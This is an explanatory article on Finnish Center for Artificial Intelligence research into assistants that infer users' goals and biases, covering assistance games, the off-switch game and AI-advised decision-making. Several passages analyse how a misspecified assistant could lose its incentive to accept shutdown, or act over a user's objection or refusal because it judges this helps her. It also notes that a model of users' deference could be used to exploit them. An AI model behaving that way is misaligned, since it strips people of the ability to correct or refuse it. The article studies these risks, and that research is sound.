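# AI assistants that model their users: research at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence

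## FCAI and the problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a research centre launched by Aalto University and the University of Helsinki. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, then joined as a third founding member, according to Aalto University's *Finnish Center of Artificial Intelligence FCAI and VTT join forces*. Some FCAI research concerns AI assistants that work out what a person wants while helping with the task, and that allow for shortcomings in the person's thinking. The assistant does not know the goal at first, and the person usually cannot state it in a form that a program could use. The work draws on statistics, psychology and decision theory. It also overlaps with a proposal from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Under this proposal, an AI should help people while remaining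 uncertain of their goals.

### The centre and its programme

FCAI holds flagship status from the Academy of Finland, a state research funder now called the Research Council of Finland. The status came with over €8 million for a four-year term from January 2019. A second term runs until the end of 2026, with funding that FCAI announced as up to just over €11 million. Together, the two grants make up less than a tenth of the €250 million that FCAI gave as its total eight-year budget. Samuel Kaski, professor of computer science at Aalto, was FCAI's director when each term was announced.

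FCAI's successor will be FCAI-X, one of six new flagships that the Research Council of Finland (Suomen Akatemia, 2026) chose in November 2026. Research consortia submitted 36 applications to the 2026 flagship call, and the Council set aside €60 million for the winners' first four years, according to its *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call* (2026). FCAI-X will develop new AI methods, with Aalto University as coordinator, according to *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (Aalto-yliopisto, 2026). The University of Turku (Turun yliopisto) is a partner. Two of the other new flagships start in January 2027, so FCAI-X presumably takes over just as FCAI's second term ends.

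FCAI's *Real AI for Real People in the Real World* sets out three objectives for the centre: data efficiency, trust and ethics, and understandability. The Interactive AI programme, which began in 2018 under Antti Oulasvirta, a professor of user interfaces at Aalto, mainly serves understandability. FCAI's *Interactive AI* states the goal as AI "that people can naturally work and solve problems with", and that aligns its objectives with theirs. A fuller statement of the programme, also titled *Interactive AI*, describes what this requires. The AI has to infer a person's goals and capabilities, perhaps from only a few observations of that person. It has to predict how its actions will affect the person, because every action is an intervention that can help or harm. It should also leave people feeling more autonomous and competent, which the programme contrasts with "automating" their tasks.

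FCAI researchers build simulations of how people behave and fit them to individuals. Many of the simulations are based on computational rationality, which treats behaviour as the best a person can do within their limits. Some early work used approximate Bayesian computation to infer users' cognitive capabilities from log data. This method runs the simulator under many candidate settings and keeps those whose output resembles the log. Later work added AI-advised decision-making, in which the assistant recommends and the user decides, and shared forms of Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money.

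A 2026 project called RealYou AI, funded by the Finnish government's innovation agency, Business Finland, is trying to turn similar ideas into products. Its named investigator is Andrew Howes, a cognitive scientist at the University of Exeter and visiting professor at ELLIS Institute Finland. According to FCAI's *ELLIS Institute Finland*, that AI institute is growing out of a research unit FCAI hosts. In Aalto University's *RealYou AI will develop the next generation of personalized AI decision assistants*, the team promises assistants that learn a person's preferences from very small amounts of interaction data, keep up as those preferences change, and collect less personal information. One use would be the "cold start" problem in online shopping, where a shop must make recommendations to a customer with no history. The announcement describes plans and reports no results. The team has yet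 to show that a model of why people choose, given only a handful of clicks, can beat an ordinary recommender trained on millions of other customers, or that the people it advises end up with better decisions.

### A goal the user cannot write down

A traveller who wants help planning one free day in a foreign city can quickly pick the better of two finished itineraries, but has trouble stating the rule behind her choice. She might say "some art, not too much walking", which doesn't specify how far she would walk to see a good gallery. She may also forget to mention that she hates eating late. An architect with a half-finished floor plan has much the same difficulty.

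Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation, which here is the itinerary so far and the hours and money left. The actions are adding a stop, dropping one, swapping two and finishing. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. For example, a booking for a popular tour may fail one time in ten. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the planner got there.

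The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes by how much the user wants them. For the traveller it might be

R(plan) = w₁ × (hours of art) − w₂ × (kilometres on foot) − w₃ × (euros spent),

with weights that she acts on but cannot state. If the assistant had the weights, only computation would remain: a planning algorithm would look for the course of action with the highest expected total reward. It does not have them. And the formula may be wrong in a worse way, because no choice of these three weights can express a dislike of late dinners.

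What the assistant does have is her behaviour. To learn anything from it, the assistant needs a user model: a formula or program that predicts what the user will do, given her goal and her limits. The commonest is the softmax choice rule,

p(a) ∝ exp(β u(a)),

where u(a) is the value of option a to the user and β sets how reliably she chooses the better option. Suppose a museum is worth 2 to her and a park 1. The rule gives the museum a probability of exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(β)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 0 she tosses a coin. At β = 1 she picks the museum 73 percent of the time, and at β = 3, 95 percent. Only the product of β and u matters, so a user with strong preferences and an unsteady hand looks exactly like one with mild preferences and a steady one.

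Bayesian updating uses the rule in reverse, to infer the goal from the choice. The assistant lists possible goals and gives each a starting probability. It multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed choice under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose there are two possible goals, "art first" (museum 2, park 1) and "fresh air first" (museum 1, park 2), equally likely at the start. The traveller picks a museum, and later picks another museum from a similar pair.

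| β in the user model | Chance that an "art first" user picks the museum | Probability of "art first" after one museum | After two museums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |

From the same two clicks, an assistant may infer nothing about the user's goal, infer something, or become nearly certain of it, depending on β, a number that its designer may simply have assumed. A user who wants fresh air and chooses with β = 1 will pick the museum by mistake 27 percent of the time. If the assistant wrongly assumes β = 3, a single such mistake leads it to assign a 95 percent probability to the wrong goal.

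The softmax rule also covers only random errors, which get rarer as the stakes rise. People have consistent habits too, such as taking the first item on a list or forgetting how long museum visits take. Here, a bias means any limit or habit that leads users away from the best choice for their own goal. A systematic bias can mislead the assistant in the same direction every time.

### From watching to helping

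Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any data, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Some further assumption has to rule it out. The traveller's choices fit a user who loves art and chooses well, but they fit equally well a user who loathes art and reliably picks what she loathes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that a preference for simple explanations does not reliably select the sensible reading. Telling the two users apart requires knowledge about people, which has to come from outside the data. FCAI takes the same view in its programme, which calls the reward function "practically impossible to learn from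 observations only". This is the best reason for bringing cognitive science into the assistant.

Watching has a more practical drawback too. By the time the assistant has seen enough, the day in the city may be over.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that learns the user's goal while helping. The assistant sees the state of the task and everything the user does, but not the goal. It keeps a probability for each possible goal, updates these probabilities after every action, and chooses the help that most reduces the expected remaining effort. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best help is PSPACE-complete even when the effect of every action is certain, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method for solving the general problem. But in a restricted class of problems, where the user can carry on much as before after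 the assistant guesses wrong, a rule that looks only one step ahead performs nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal from the start. In tests with people, the assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments and in finding folders on a desktop computer.

The user in that model acts as if nobody were trying to infer her goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead describes an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Because both gain when the robot learns this function, the person has a reason to choose actions that help the robot infer it.

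Their example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ, and only the user knows θ. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the user considers only her own turn, she makes two staples. An assistant that interprets this as ordinary expert behaviour concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps by a lot, and makes 90 more, for a joint total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 points on her turn, but an assistant that understands the hint makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The best behaviour for a user with an attentive assistant can therefore differ from her best behaviour alone. Plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as she would alone, so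 it will misinterpret the hint.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares systems that learn the goal before they act with assistants that learn it while they help. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, and it does not know which filling she prefers. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make the dough now and ask about the filling when she is free. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot do this, because it cannot plan to ask a question later. It also cannot tell which questions are worth asking. If only one restaurant near the traveller's last stop is open, her taste in food makes no difference to the plan, and an assistant that learns and plans together does not need to ask about it. These demonstrations used simulated users in small simulated worlds. They establish that the advantage exists,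 but not how large it would be for a person with a real task, and learning and planning together is harder to compute.

### Why uncertainty favours asking

The example of dough before filling is one case of a wider argument. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when a robot would do better to let a person switch it off than to continue. The arithmetic is simple enough to work through with the traveller example.

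Suppose the assistant is about to buy its user a non-refundable concert ticket. It assigns a 60 percent probability to her loving the idea, worth +10 to her, and 40 percent to her hating it, worth −10. Buying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and she always answers correctly, she accepts only if she loves the idea, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking is therefore better than buying at once if the interruption reduces the value to her by less than 4. The assistant needs no separate rule about obedience, because her refusal is evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise. An assistant that is certain of the reward function gains nothing from her answer, so in this argument it has no reason to wait for one.

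She may also answer wrongly. If she gives the right answer with probability q, whether the concert is good or bad for her, and the assistant puts probability p, above one half, on its being good, then buying at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p + q − 1). Asking is better exactly when q is greater than p, so at these even stakes the assistant should defer as long as it expects her to be right more often than it expects to be right itself. Under the softmax rule, q equals 1 / (1 + exp(−10β)), so a β of 0.1 makes q 73 percent. The assistant should then ask if p is 60 percent, but buy at once if p is 95 percent.

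The argument therefore depends mainly on the assistant correctly interpreting the user's answers. Both p and q come from the assistant's own model, and the calculation does not check that model against the world. This problem is worst under misspecification, when the true user or goal is outside the set of possibilities the assistant considers. For example, the traveller who hates late dinners keeps rejecting itineraries, but the reward function has no term for dinner time. The assistant can attribute her rejections to the walking or the price, or it can conclude that she chooses erratically and lower its estimate of β. Either way, it may become more confident in the wrong weights, and if its estimate of β is low enough, it will buy the ticket over her objection because it calculates that this helps her.

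In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed formal cases where an error in the set of possible reward functions removes the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey concluded that obedience should depend on a smaller component that people can verify, rather than on the whole inference system being correct. An assistant that only makes recommendations, leaving every action to the user, is a modest step in that direction. The user can then reject a recommendation regardless of what the assistant has inferred about her, although a bad model can still lead to bad advice.

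## An assistant that advises: zero-shot assistance in sequential decisions

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) developed AI-advised decision-making (AIAD), in which the assistant only recommends. It watches the user work and uses what it infers about the user to keep suggesting a next step. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant starts without knowing the user's reward function or biases and must infer both during a single attempt at a single problem. For example, an architect who designs a house for new clients has never pursued exactly that goal before, so no record of her earlier work would reveal it.

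The assistant starts with a full description of the task, except for the reward function. It also has a user model and a starting probability for each possible reward function and bias.

### How the user responds to advice

The user model has two steps, because De Peuter and Kaski assume that people settle for a suggestion only if they can't find something better themselves. The user first picks an action a with a version of the softmax rule,

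p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(β₁ Q(a)).

Here Q(a) is the value that the user sees in taking action a and carrying on from there, and p₀(a) allows for a prior leaning towards some actions. The user then compares this choice with the recommended action a′, and switches to it with probability

p(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

If the advice looks as good as the user's own idea, the user switches half the time. The better the advice looks by comparison, the more likely the user is to switch. De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ higher than β₁, ten times higher in one test, because choosing between two options is easier than searching through a hundred.

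Q is the value as the user sees it, which may differ from the true value. A user may plan using a simplified version of the problem, with some options missing or some quantities misjudged. The bias parameters describe those simplifications.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three hypotheses about the traveller are equally likely: she likes museums and has no bias, she likes museums but refuses any distant addition to her plan, or she dislikes museums. Let β₂ be 20, and let a museum look better than her own choice by 0.1 if she likes museums and worse by 0.1 if she doesn't. The assistant recommends a museum on the far side of the city, and she rejects it. The chance of this rejection is 12 percent for the unbiased museum lover, 100 percent for the one who refuses distant additions, and 88 percent for the one who dislikes museums. Next, the assistant recommends a museum around the corner,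 and she accepts.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After she rejects the distant museum | After she accepts the nearby museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes museums, unbiased | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Likes museums, refuses distant additions | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Dislikes museums | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The assistant ends up about 90 percent sure that she likes museums. Another assistant, whose user model doesn't include the bias, starts with even odds that she likes them. Her rejection lowers its estimate to 12 percent, and her acceptance raises it back to exactly 50 percent, where it started.

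### Choosing what to recommend

Giving advice is itself a Markov decision process. The states are those of the user's task, the actions are the possible recommendations, and the rewards are the user's. A recommendation changes the state only through what the user does with it:

T′(s′ | s, a′) = Σₐ π(a | s, a′; ω, θ) T(s′ | s, a).

T gives the task's transition probabilities, and π is the user model's prediction for a user with reward parameters ω and bias parameters θ. Each kind of user gives rise to a different problem of this form, and because the assistant cannot observe ω or θ, it cannot determine in advance which one it faces.

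Some advice is therefore worth giving for what the assistant will learn from the response. After the first rejection in the illustration, the traveller would very probably reject a second distant museum too, which would leave the assistant only 57 percent sure that the traveller likes museums. The response to the nearby museum would largely settle whether they do.

De Peuter and Kaski's planner takes this into account through Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages the results. On each pass, it draws a new hypothetical user from the assistant's current probabilities, simulates how that user would respond to a series of recommendations, and scores the outcome by that user's reward function. The branches of the tree record the responses. Most of the passes that go down the branch for "rejected the distant museum" involve users who would reject it, so the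 scores on that branch already reflect what the assistant would learn from the rejection. Advice that helps distinguish between kinds of user scores higher because it allows better advice later, so the planner needs no separate bonus for gathering information.

The method is slow. In the day-trip test below, an average run took about ten hours of processor time. The planner made 750,000 passes for each recommendation, even though it looked only two recommendations ahead.

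### Planning a day trip

In this test, a simulated user chose from 100 sights. Each had a location, a visiting time, an admission price and some of 20 topics. The value of a trip was the product of two scores. The first was the total visiting time, with each sight weighted by how well its topics matched the user's interests. The second fell from 1 towards 0 as the total admission cost rose. Walking used up time, and once a trip exceeded 12 hours, the user could only remove sights. About half of the users had an anchoring bias, a reluctance to change an existing design much, and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

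De Peuter and Kaski compared AIAD with four baselines over 75 runs:

- an unassisted user;
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which the assistant watched the user work for a while and then planned the trip itself;
- preference learning, in which the user chose between pairs of trips before the assistant took over;
- partial automation, in which the assistant edited the trip but could hand single steps to the user when it was too uncertain.

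They also tried a hybrid that could either give advice or edit the trip directly. Each user action or answered question counted as one interaction. Advice alone was significantly better than every baseline from 18 interactions onward, and the hybrid was from eight onward. Advice starts slowly because every change to the trip requires a user action, whereas automation can fill the day at once.

The anchoring bias accounts for much of the difference between 18 and eight. In a further 50 runs, where no user had the bias and the assistant knew this, advice alone took the lead after nine interactions and automation added no significant advantage. The hybrid seems to have done so well with biased users because it could insert distant sights that they would have refused. This helped the simulated users, whose reward function counts walking only as lost time. But a real traveller with sore feet would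 have a good reason to refuse the same sights, and an assistant with this set of reward functions would attribute her refusal to a bias and overrule her. Behaviour alone cannot always separate goals from biases, and here the distinction depends on what the designers chose to call a bias.

Inferring the bias helped the simulated users. The assistant identified it with 95 percent accuracy after two interactions. Variants that assumed nobody had the bias, or that everybody did, fell significantly behind after 11 interactions. Until then, inferring the bias made little difference because there were still attractive sights nearby.

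### Managing an inventory

The inventory test involved production decisions, which users usually can't undo, unlike additions to a day trip. A simulated user ran a business with three products and, at each step, could make at most 12 units in total before seeing the demand. Unsold units cost money to store, and unmet demand lost the business future sales, as when a bakery runs out of croissants and its customers go elsewhere. The user planned for a single level of demand, the mean plus θ standard deviations, instead of the full range of possible demand. A user with a positive θ is an optimist who tends to make too much, and one with a negative θ is a pessimist who tends to run out.

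De Peuter and Kaski ran this test 20 times, with 50 steps in each run. The table gives the mean total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

| Method | Reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (AIAD), bias inferred | 185.5 | 8.5 |
| Advice, every user assumed optimistic | 179.9 | 8.8 |
| Advice, no bias assumed | 175.5 | 9.4 |
| Advice, every user assumed pessimistic | 173.3 | 9.2 |
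| Advice plus automation | 175.0 | 8.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then automation | 165.6 | 9.0 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 8.7 |
| Unassisted user | 123.7 | 11.7 |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 | 7.6 |

When AIAD inferred the user's bias, its advice achieved a reward within about two points of automation with the true reward function. Within each run, every method helped the same simulated user with the same problem, so the results could be compared in pairs. In that comparison, this version of AIAD was significantly better than all the baselines and all the versions that assumed a bias, even though the standard errors look large next to some of the gaps. Most of the gain came from giving advice at all. An assistant that assumed no bias raised the reward by about 52 points over the unassisted user, and inferring the bias added another ten.

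The ranking also depends on how much work the user is willing to do. Advice alone required a decision from the user at all 50 steps. If the user wanted to make very few decisions, automating from the starting probabilities without consulting the user worked best. From 19 interactions until just before the end, the hybrid did best. Its lower final score is a little odd, since it could have given advice every time, but approximate planning is the likely cause.

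### When bad advice gets through

AIAD inferred the day-trip users' goals slightly more accurately than the automating methods did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain AIAD's lead. They give more credit to the user's ability to refuse advice. The assistant tracked 1,024 candidate users, too few to cover all the possible reward functions, and late in the episode all the methods had low uncertainty but large errors in their beliefs about the user. An automating assistant puts the resulting mistakes directly into the trip, whereas the user can reject an adviser's bad suggestions.

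How much protection this gives depends on the switching rule. With β₂ at 20, the user accepts a suggestion that looks worse than her own choice by 0.1 about 12 percent of the time, and one that looks worse by 0.5 about once in 22,000 times. But the rule depends only on how suggestions look to her, so if she mistakes a harmful suggestion for an improvement of 0.1, she accepts it 88 percent of the time.

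De Peuter and Kaski simulated every user in both tests, drawing them from the same family of user models that the assistant used to interpret them. The one small mismatch was in the day-trip test, where the assistant assumed a β₁ of 2 for everyone while the true values ranged from 1 to 4. This did not affect the quality of its help. They did not test what happens when the user model itself is wrong, for example when a user tends to trust whatever the computer proposes, although they think it unlikely that anyone could build a perfect model of a person.

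Real people often follow bad advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was wrong in a quarter of the trials. They overrode 44 percent of the wrong advice with one interface and 35 percent with another. With the first interface, they also overrode more of the correct advice, 32 percent compared with 23, so it made them reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Under De Peuter and Kaski's switching rule, a user who accepts helpful advice 77 percent of the time would also reject equally harmful advice 77 percent of the time. With the second interface, participants accepted 77 percent of the correct advice but rejected only 35 percent of the wrong advice, presumably because they often couldn't tell which was which.

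*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned them nothing, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them override the AI more often, so users with a stake in the outcome may be better at rejecting bad advice. An assistant can also account for users' tendency to defer if its user model includes it, though the same knowledge would make users easier to exploit.

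### Advice compared with assistance games

In the earlier assistance games of Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their colleagues, the assistant already knows any biases the user has, and only the user's goal is hidden. De Peuter and Kaski used partial automation to represent this approach, and rebuilt it to infer biases as well. It represents the approach rather loosely, because in the inventory test it never consulted the user, so its score of 163.1 is that of a planner using only its starting probabilities.

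An assistant that acts can leave its user with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. The only sensible next move for her shape also suits the other one. Suppose the robot assumes she moves as if she were working alone, and initially gives the right shape a 30 percent probability. Her most informative move raises this only to 46 percent, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that allows for her using moves to signal which shape she wants avoids this problem. An adviser also avoids it, because she can decline the last block. People seem to feel the difference. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were more likely to turn down AI help when the AI would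 act for them than when it would advise on the same task.

Previously, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, scaled them up to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. In their version of the building game Minecraft, the user and the assistant can both place and break blocks, but only the user can see the plan of the house. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the user will do next, and plans its actions with a tree search based on these predictions. With simulated users, it built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the user's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

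They then tested the assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On average, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0, with 90 percent confidence intervals of about half a point or less either way. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others. This is much better evidence about real users than there is for AIAD, although it comes from Minecraft, where a misplaced block is easy to remove.

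Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight user models. Those that only planned for high reward, including one that approximated the softmax rule, predicted real builders' actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. AIAD's user model also derives behaviour from planning and a softmax choice. It includes short-sightedness and specific errors, but nobody has checked its predictions against people planning trips or managing stock.

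In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair is guaranteed to earn close to 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) or more of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too.

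*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to assistants based on language models. Given an ambiguous request, the system lists possible intentions and estimates how much better it could act if the user answered a question. It asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The user was simulated by a language model that differed from the assistant's internal user model, so the experiment is a modest test of the kind of mismatch that De Peuter and Kaski left out.

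### Learning from a refusal

Kaski's group has since looked more closely at why users refuse. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, replace the fixed 500-metre limit with a gradual one: the further a proposal departs from the current state, the harder it is to evaluate, and the more likely the user is to reject it. The probability of acceptance is

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)])),

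where ΔV is the gain in value to the user, d is the distance of the proposal, g turns distance into difficulty, ρ sets how much difficulty puts this user off, and κ sets how decisively the user responds. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code because checking it would take all afternoon.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the user will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about ρ. In one of their examples, the gain equals the distance, the difficulty equals the distance squared, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The user is then equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at about distance 3, where the user accepts only about one time in six.

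They tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it will learn from the user's response. Each simulated user had a preferred end point on a branching path and responded according to the formula above. When distant proposals were hard to evaluate, the planner got users to their goal in 51.5 percent of runs. The better of two planners that looked only one step ahead did so in 21.5 percent, and a planner given the user's parameters did so in 99 percent. When distant proposals were easier to evaluate, the new planner had no advantage. Its objective counts only the value of the final state, so a refusal carries no penalty beyond the lost turn. A real person might lose patience with an assistant that makes proposals it expects her to turn down.

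Advice can also be a reminder rather than a recommended action. In *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), an assistant estimates how quickly a simulated user forgets, then chooses whether to do nothing, remind the user of something seen earlier, or recommend a move.

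## How the assistant models a user who teaches, errs and chooses in context

A film service that asks viewers whether they liked a film usually treats each answer as noisy evidence of their opinion of it. But viewers soon notice that their answers change what the service recommends next, and some give a mediocre documentary a thumbs-up because they want more documentaries. If the system takes the thumbs-up literally, it overestimates how much they liked that film and doesn't recognize that they were asking for more documentaries.

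### Users who steer

Kaski's group built a user model for people who answer this way. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) studied an assistant with a multi-armed bandit problem, in which it must find the good options among many with unknown payoffs, without wasting many tries on the rest. In their main test, the options are words. The user has a target word in mind, and the assistant asks yes-or-no questions about one word at a time. Each word has a list of numerical features x, and a user who answers literally says yes with probability σ(x·θ), where θ holds the user's weights on those features and σ turns any number into a probability. The assistant draws one plausible θ from its current beliefs and asks about the word that would be best if that θ were true.

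A user who steers the assistant faces their own Markov decision process. The state is the history of questions and answers, the actions are yes and no, and the transitions depend on how the assistant learns and picks its next question. The reward is the relevance of the words the assistant later asks about. In one example, ten options lie in a row, with two clusters of good ones. The assistant first asks about the sixth option, to which a user answering literally would have a 6 percent chance of saying yes. The steering user should say yes anyway, because that makes the assistant more likely to look next near the better cluster.

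The assistant then runs this reasoning backwards. It assumes that the user gives answer y with probability

p(y) ∝ exp(β Q(y; θ)),

which is the softmax rule applied to answers. Q is the value of the answer to a user with weights θ. If the user plans only one question ahead, Q is the average relevance of the next word that the assistant would ask about. The assistant works out how a user with each possible θ would steer, and shifts its belief towards the weights that predict the answer it got.

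Suppose there are two options with no features in common. If the assistant takes the user's answers literally, a yes to one option gives it no information about the other, so it has to try both several times. If the user steers perfectly, a single answer about either option is enough to show which is better.

Peltola and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 100 words and 30 questions. Simulated users who steered got better results than literal ones even from an assistant that took their answers literally, and the results improved markedly again when the assistant allowed for steering. The opposite mismatch did real damage. If the user answered literally and the assistant assumed steering, it interpreted a plain "no" as a request for whatever it would have shown next. The remedy was a mixture,

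p(y) = (1 − α) p_literal(y) + α p_steering(y),

in which the assistant infers α along with θ. With either kind of user, the mixture performed about as well as the correct model.

Peltola and colleagues also tested the mixture on ten university students and researchers. Each participant went through 20 target words with the mixture assistant and with a literal one, answering 15 questions per round. The order was random, and participants didn't know which assistant they were using. The mixture assistant found relevant words faster, and the difference was significant at the 0.01 level after 12 questions. However, the instructions encouraged people to teach, since they said that participants were helping a system find the word as fast as possible and could earn an extra cinema ticket for speed. In Aalto University's *Designing AI that understands humans' goals better*, Kaski said that such systems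 could so far understand users' goals "only in very simple situations".

The simulated user who steers also believes that the assistant takes answers literally. Real users may work out that it doesn't, and change how they steer. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, sort user models by how far this reasoning goes:

| Level | What the assistant assumes about the user |
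|---|---|
| 0 | Pursues no goal and simply reacts |
| 1 | Pursues a goal, but doesn't think of the assistant as pursuing one |
| 2 | Also understands that the assistant pursues a goal |
| 3 | Also understands that the assistant will interpret the user's actions as aimed at a goal |

Most recommenders use level 0. Higher levels can explain more behaviour, but they allow more explanations of the same act. For example, a user may reach for a tool because she needs it, or because she expects the assistant to see her reaching and help with something else. Higher levels also take more computation, because if the user plans several steps ahead, the assistant has to solve a planning problem every time it checks how well one candidate model of the user fits the data.

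### Doing the best one can

In AIAD, De Peuter and Kaski specified the users' biases by hand, such as a refusal to consider sights more than 500 metres away. Computational rationality offers a way to derive such habits instead. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) argues that users do what is best for them given the limits of their cognition and their experience of the task. The modeller specifies a reward and a set of limits, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the best behaviour within those limits. Mistakes and odd habits should then emerge without anyone programming them.

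Typing on a phone is a good test because the eyes must both guide the finger and check the text. *CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a typist who sees sharply only in a small area, whose finger gets less accurate as it speeds up, and whose memory of the typed text fades. The simulated typist's certainty about the text is exp(−λτ), where τ is the time since the last check and λ is the rate of forgetting. With λ at 0.2, certainty falls to 67 percent by τ = 2. The reward rises with accuracy and falls with time, so the simulated typist has to work out when checking the text is worth the delay.

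The simulated typist learned to type without human data. Shi and colleagues then adjusted three numbers, for eyesight, finger accuracy and memory, to match recordings of 30 people who each typed 20 Finnish sentences.

| Average per sentence | People, one finger | Model, one finger | People, two thumbs | Model, two thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 27.2 | 28.9 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Backspaces | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
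| Glances at the text | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Time looking at the keyboard | 70% | 71% | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong characters left in | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The researchers chose the three numbers to match speed, backspaces and glances, so agreement on those measures is a fairly weak test of the model. They did not fit the time spent looking at the keyboard, which the model predicted almost exactly for typing with one finger but got badly wrong for two thumbs. The model also underestimated the effect of age. In a much larger dataset, people in their fifties typed about 12 words per minute slower than teenagers, but the model predicted a difference of about five.

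Two later models extend this work. *Typoist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models several sources of error, where earlier models covered only slips of the finger, and adds a controller that divides limited attention between detecting errors and fixing them. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) models the choice between typing a word out and using the keyboard's suggestion. This is a small version of the choice an AIAD user faces, but the model also includes the effort of looking at the suggestion, which AIAD's switching rule leaves out.

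Forgetting can also produce behaviour that looks like indecision. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu and colleagues simulated a user who sees an object in a room and must then walk down a corridor to the matching object. At every step, each stored sighting disappears with probability θ. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the match. At θ = 0.4 the user learns to look for longer before leaving, and at 0.7 to go back and check. At θ = 1 looking is pointless, so the user guesses. The assistant recovered θ accurately from at most 100 observed steps by tracking many candidate users and what each would still remember. However, the assistant started with the right family of memory models and knew everything else about the task.

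Each of these models covers one task, and someone had to design its reward. A project funded by the European Research Council aims to remove both restrictions. *Artificial users for human-like behaviour simulation*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes simulated users that are meant to learn skills as people do, operate unfamiliar interfaces and take instructions in ordinary language. Designers could then test an interface on them before recruiting people.

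### Choices that depend on what else is on offer

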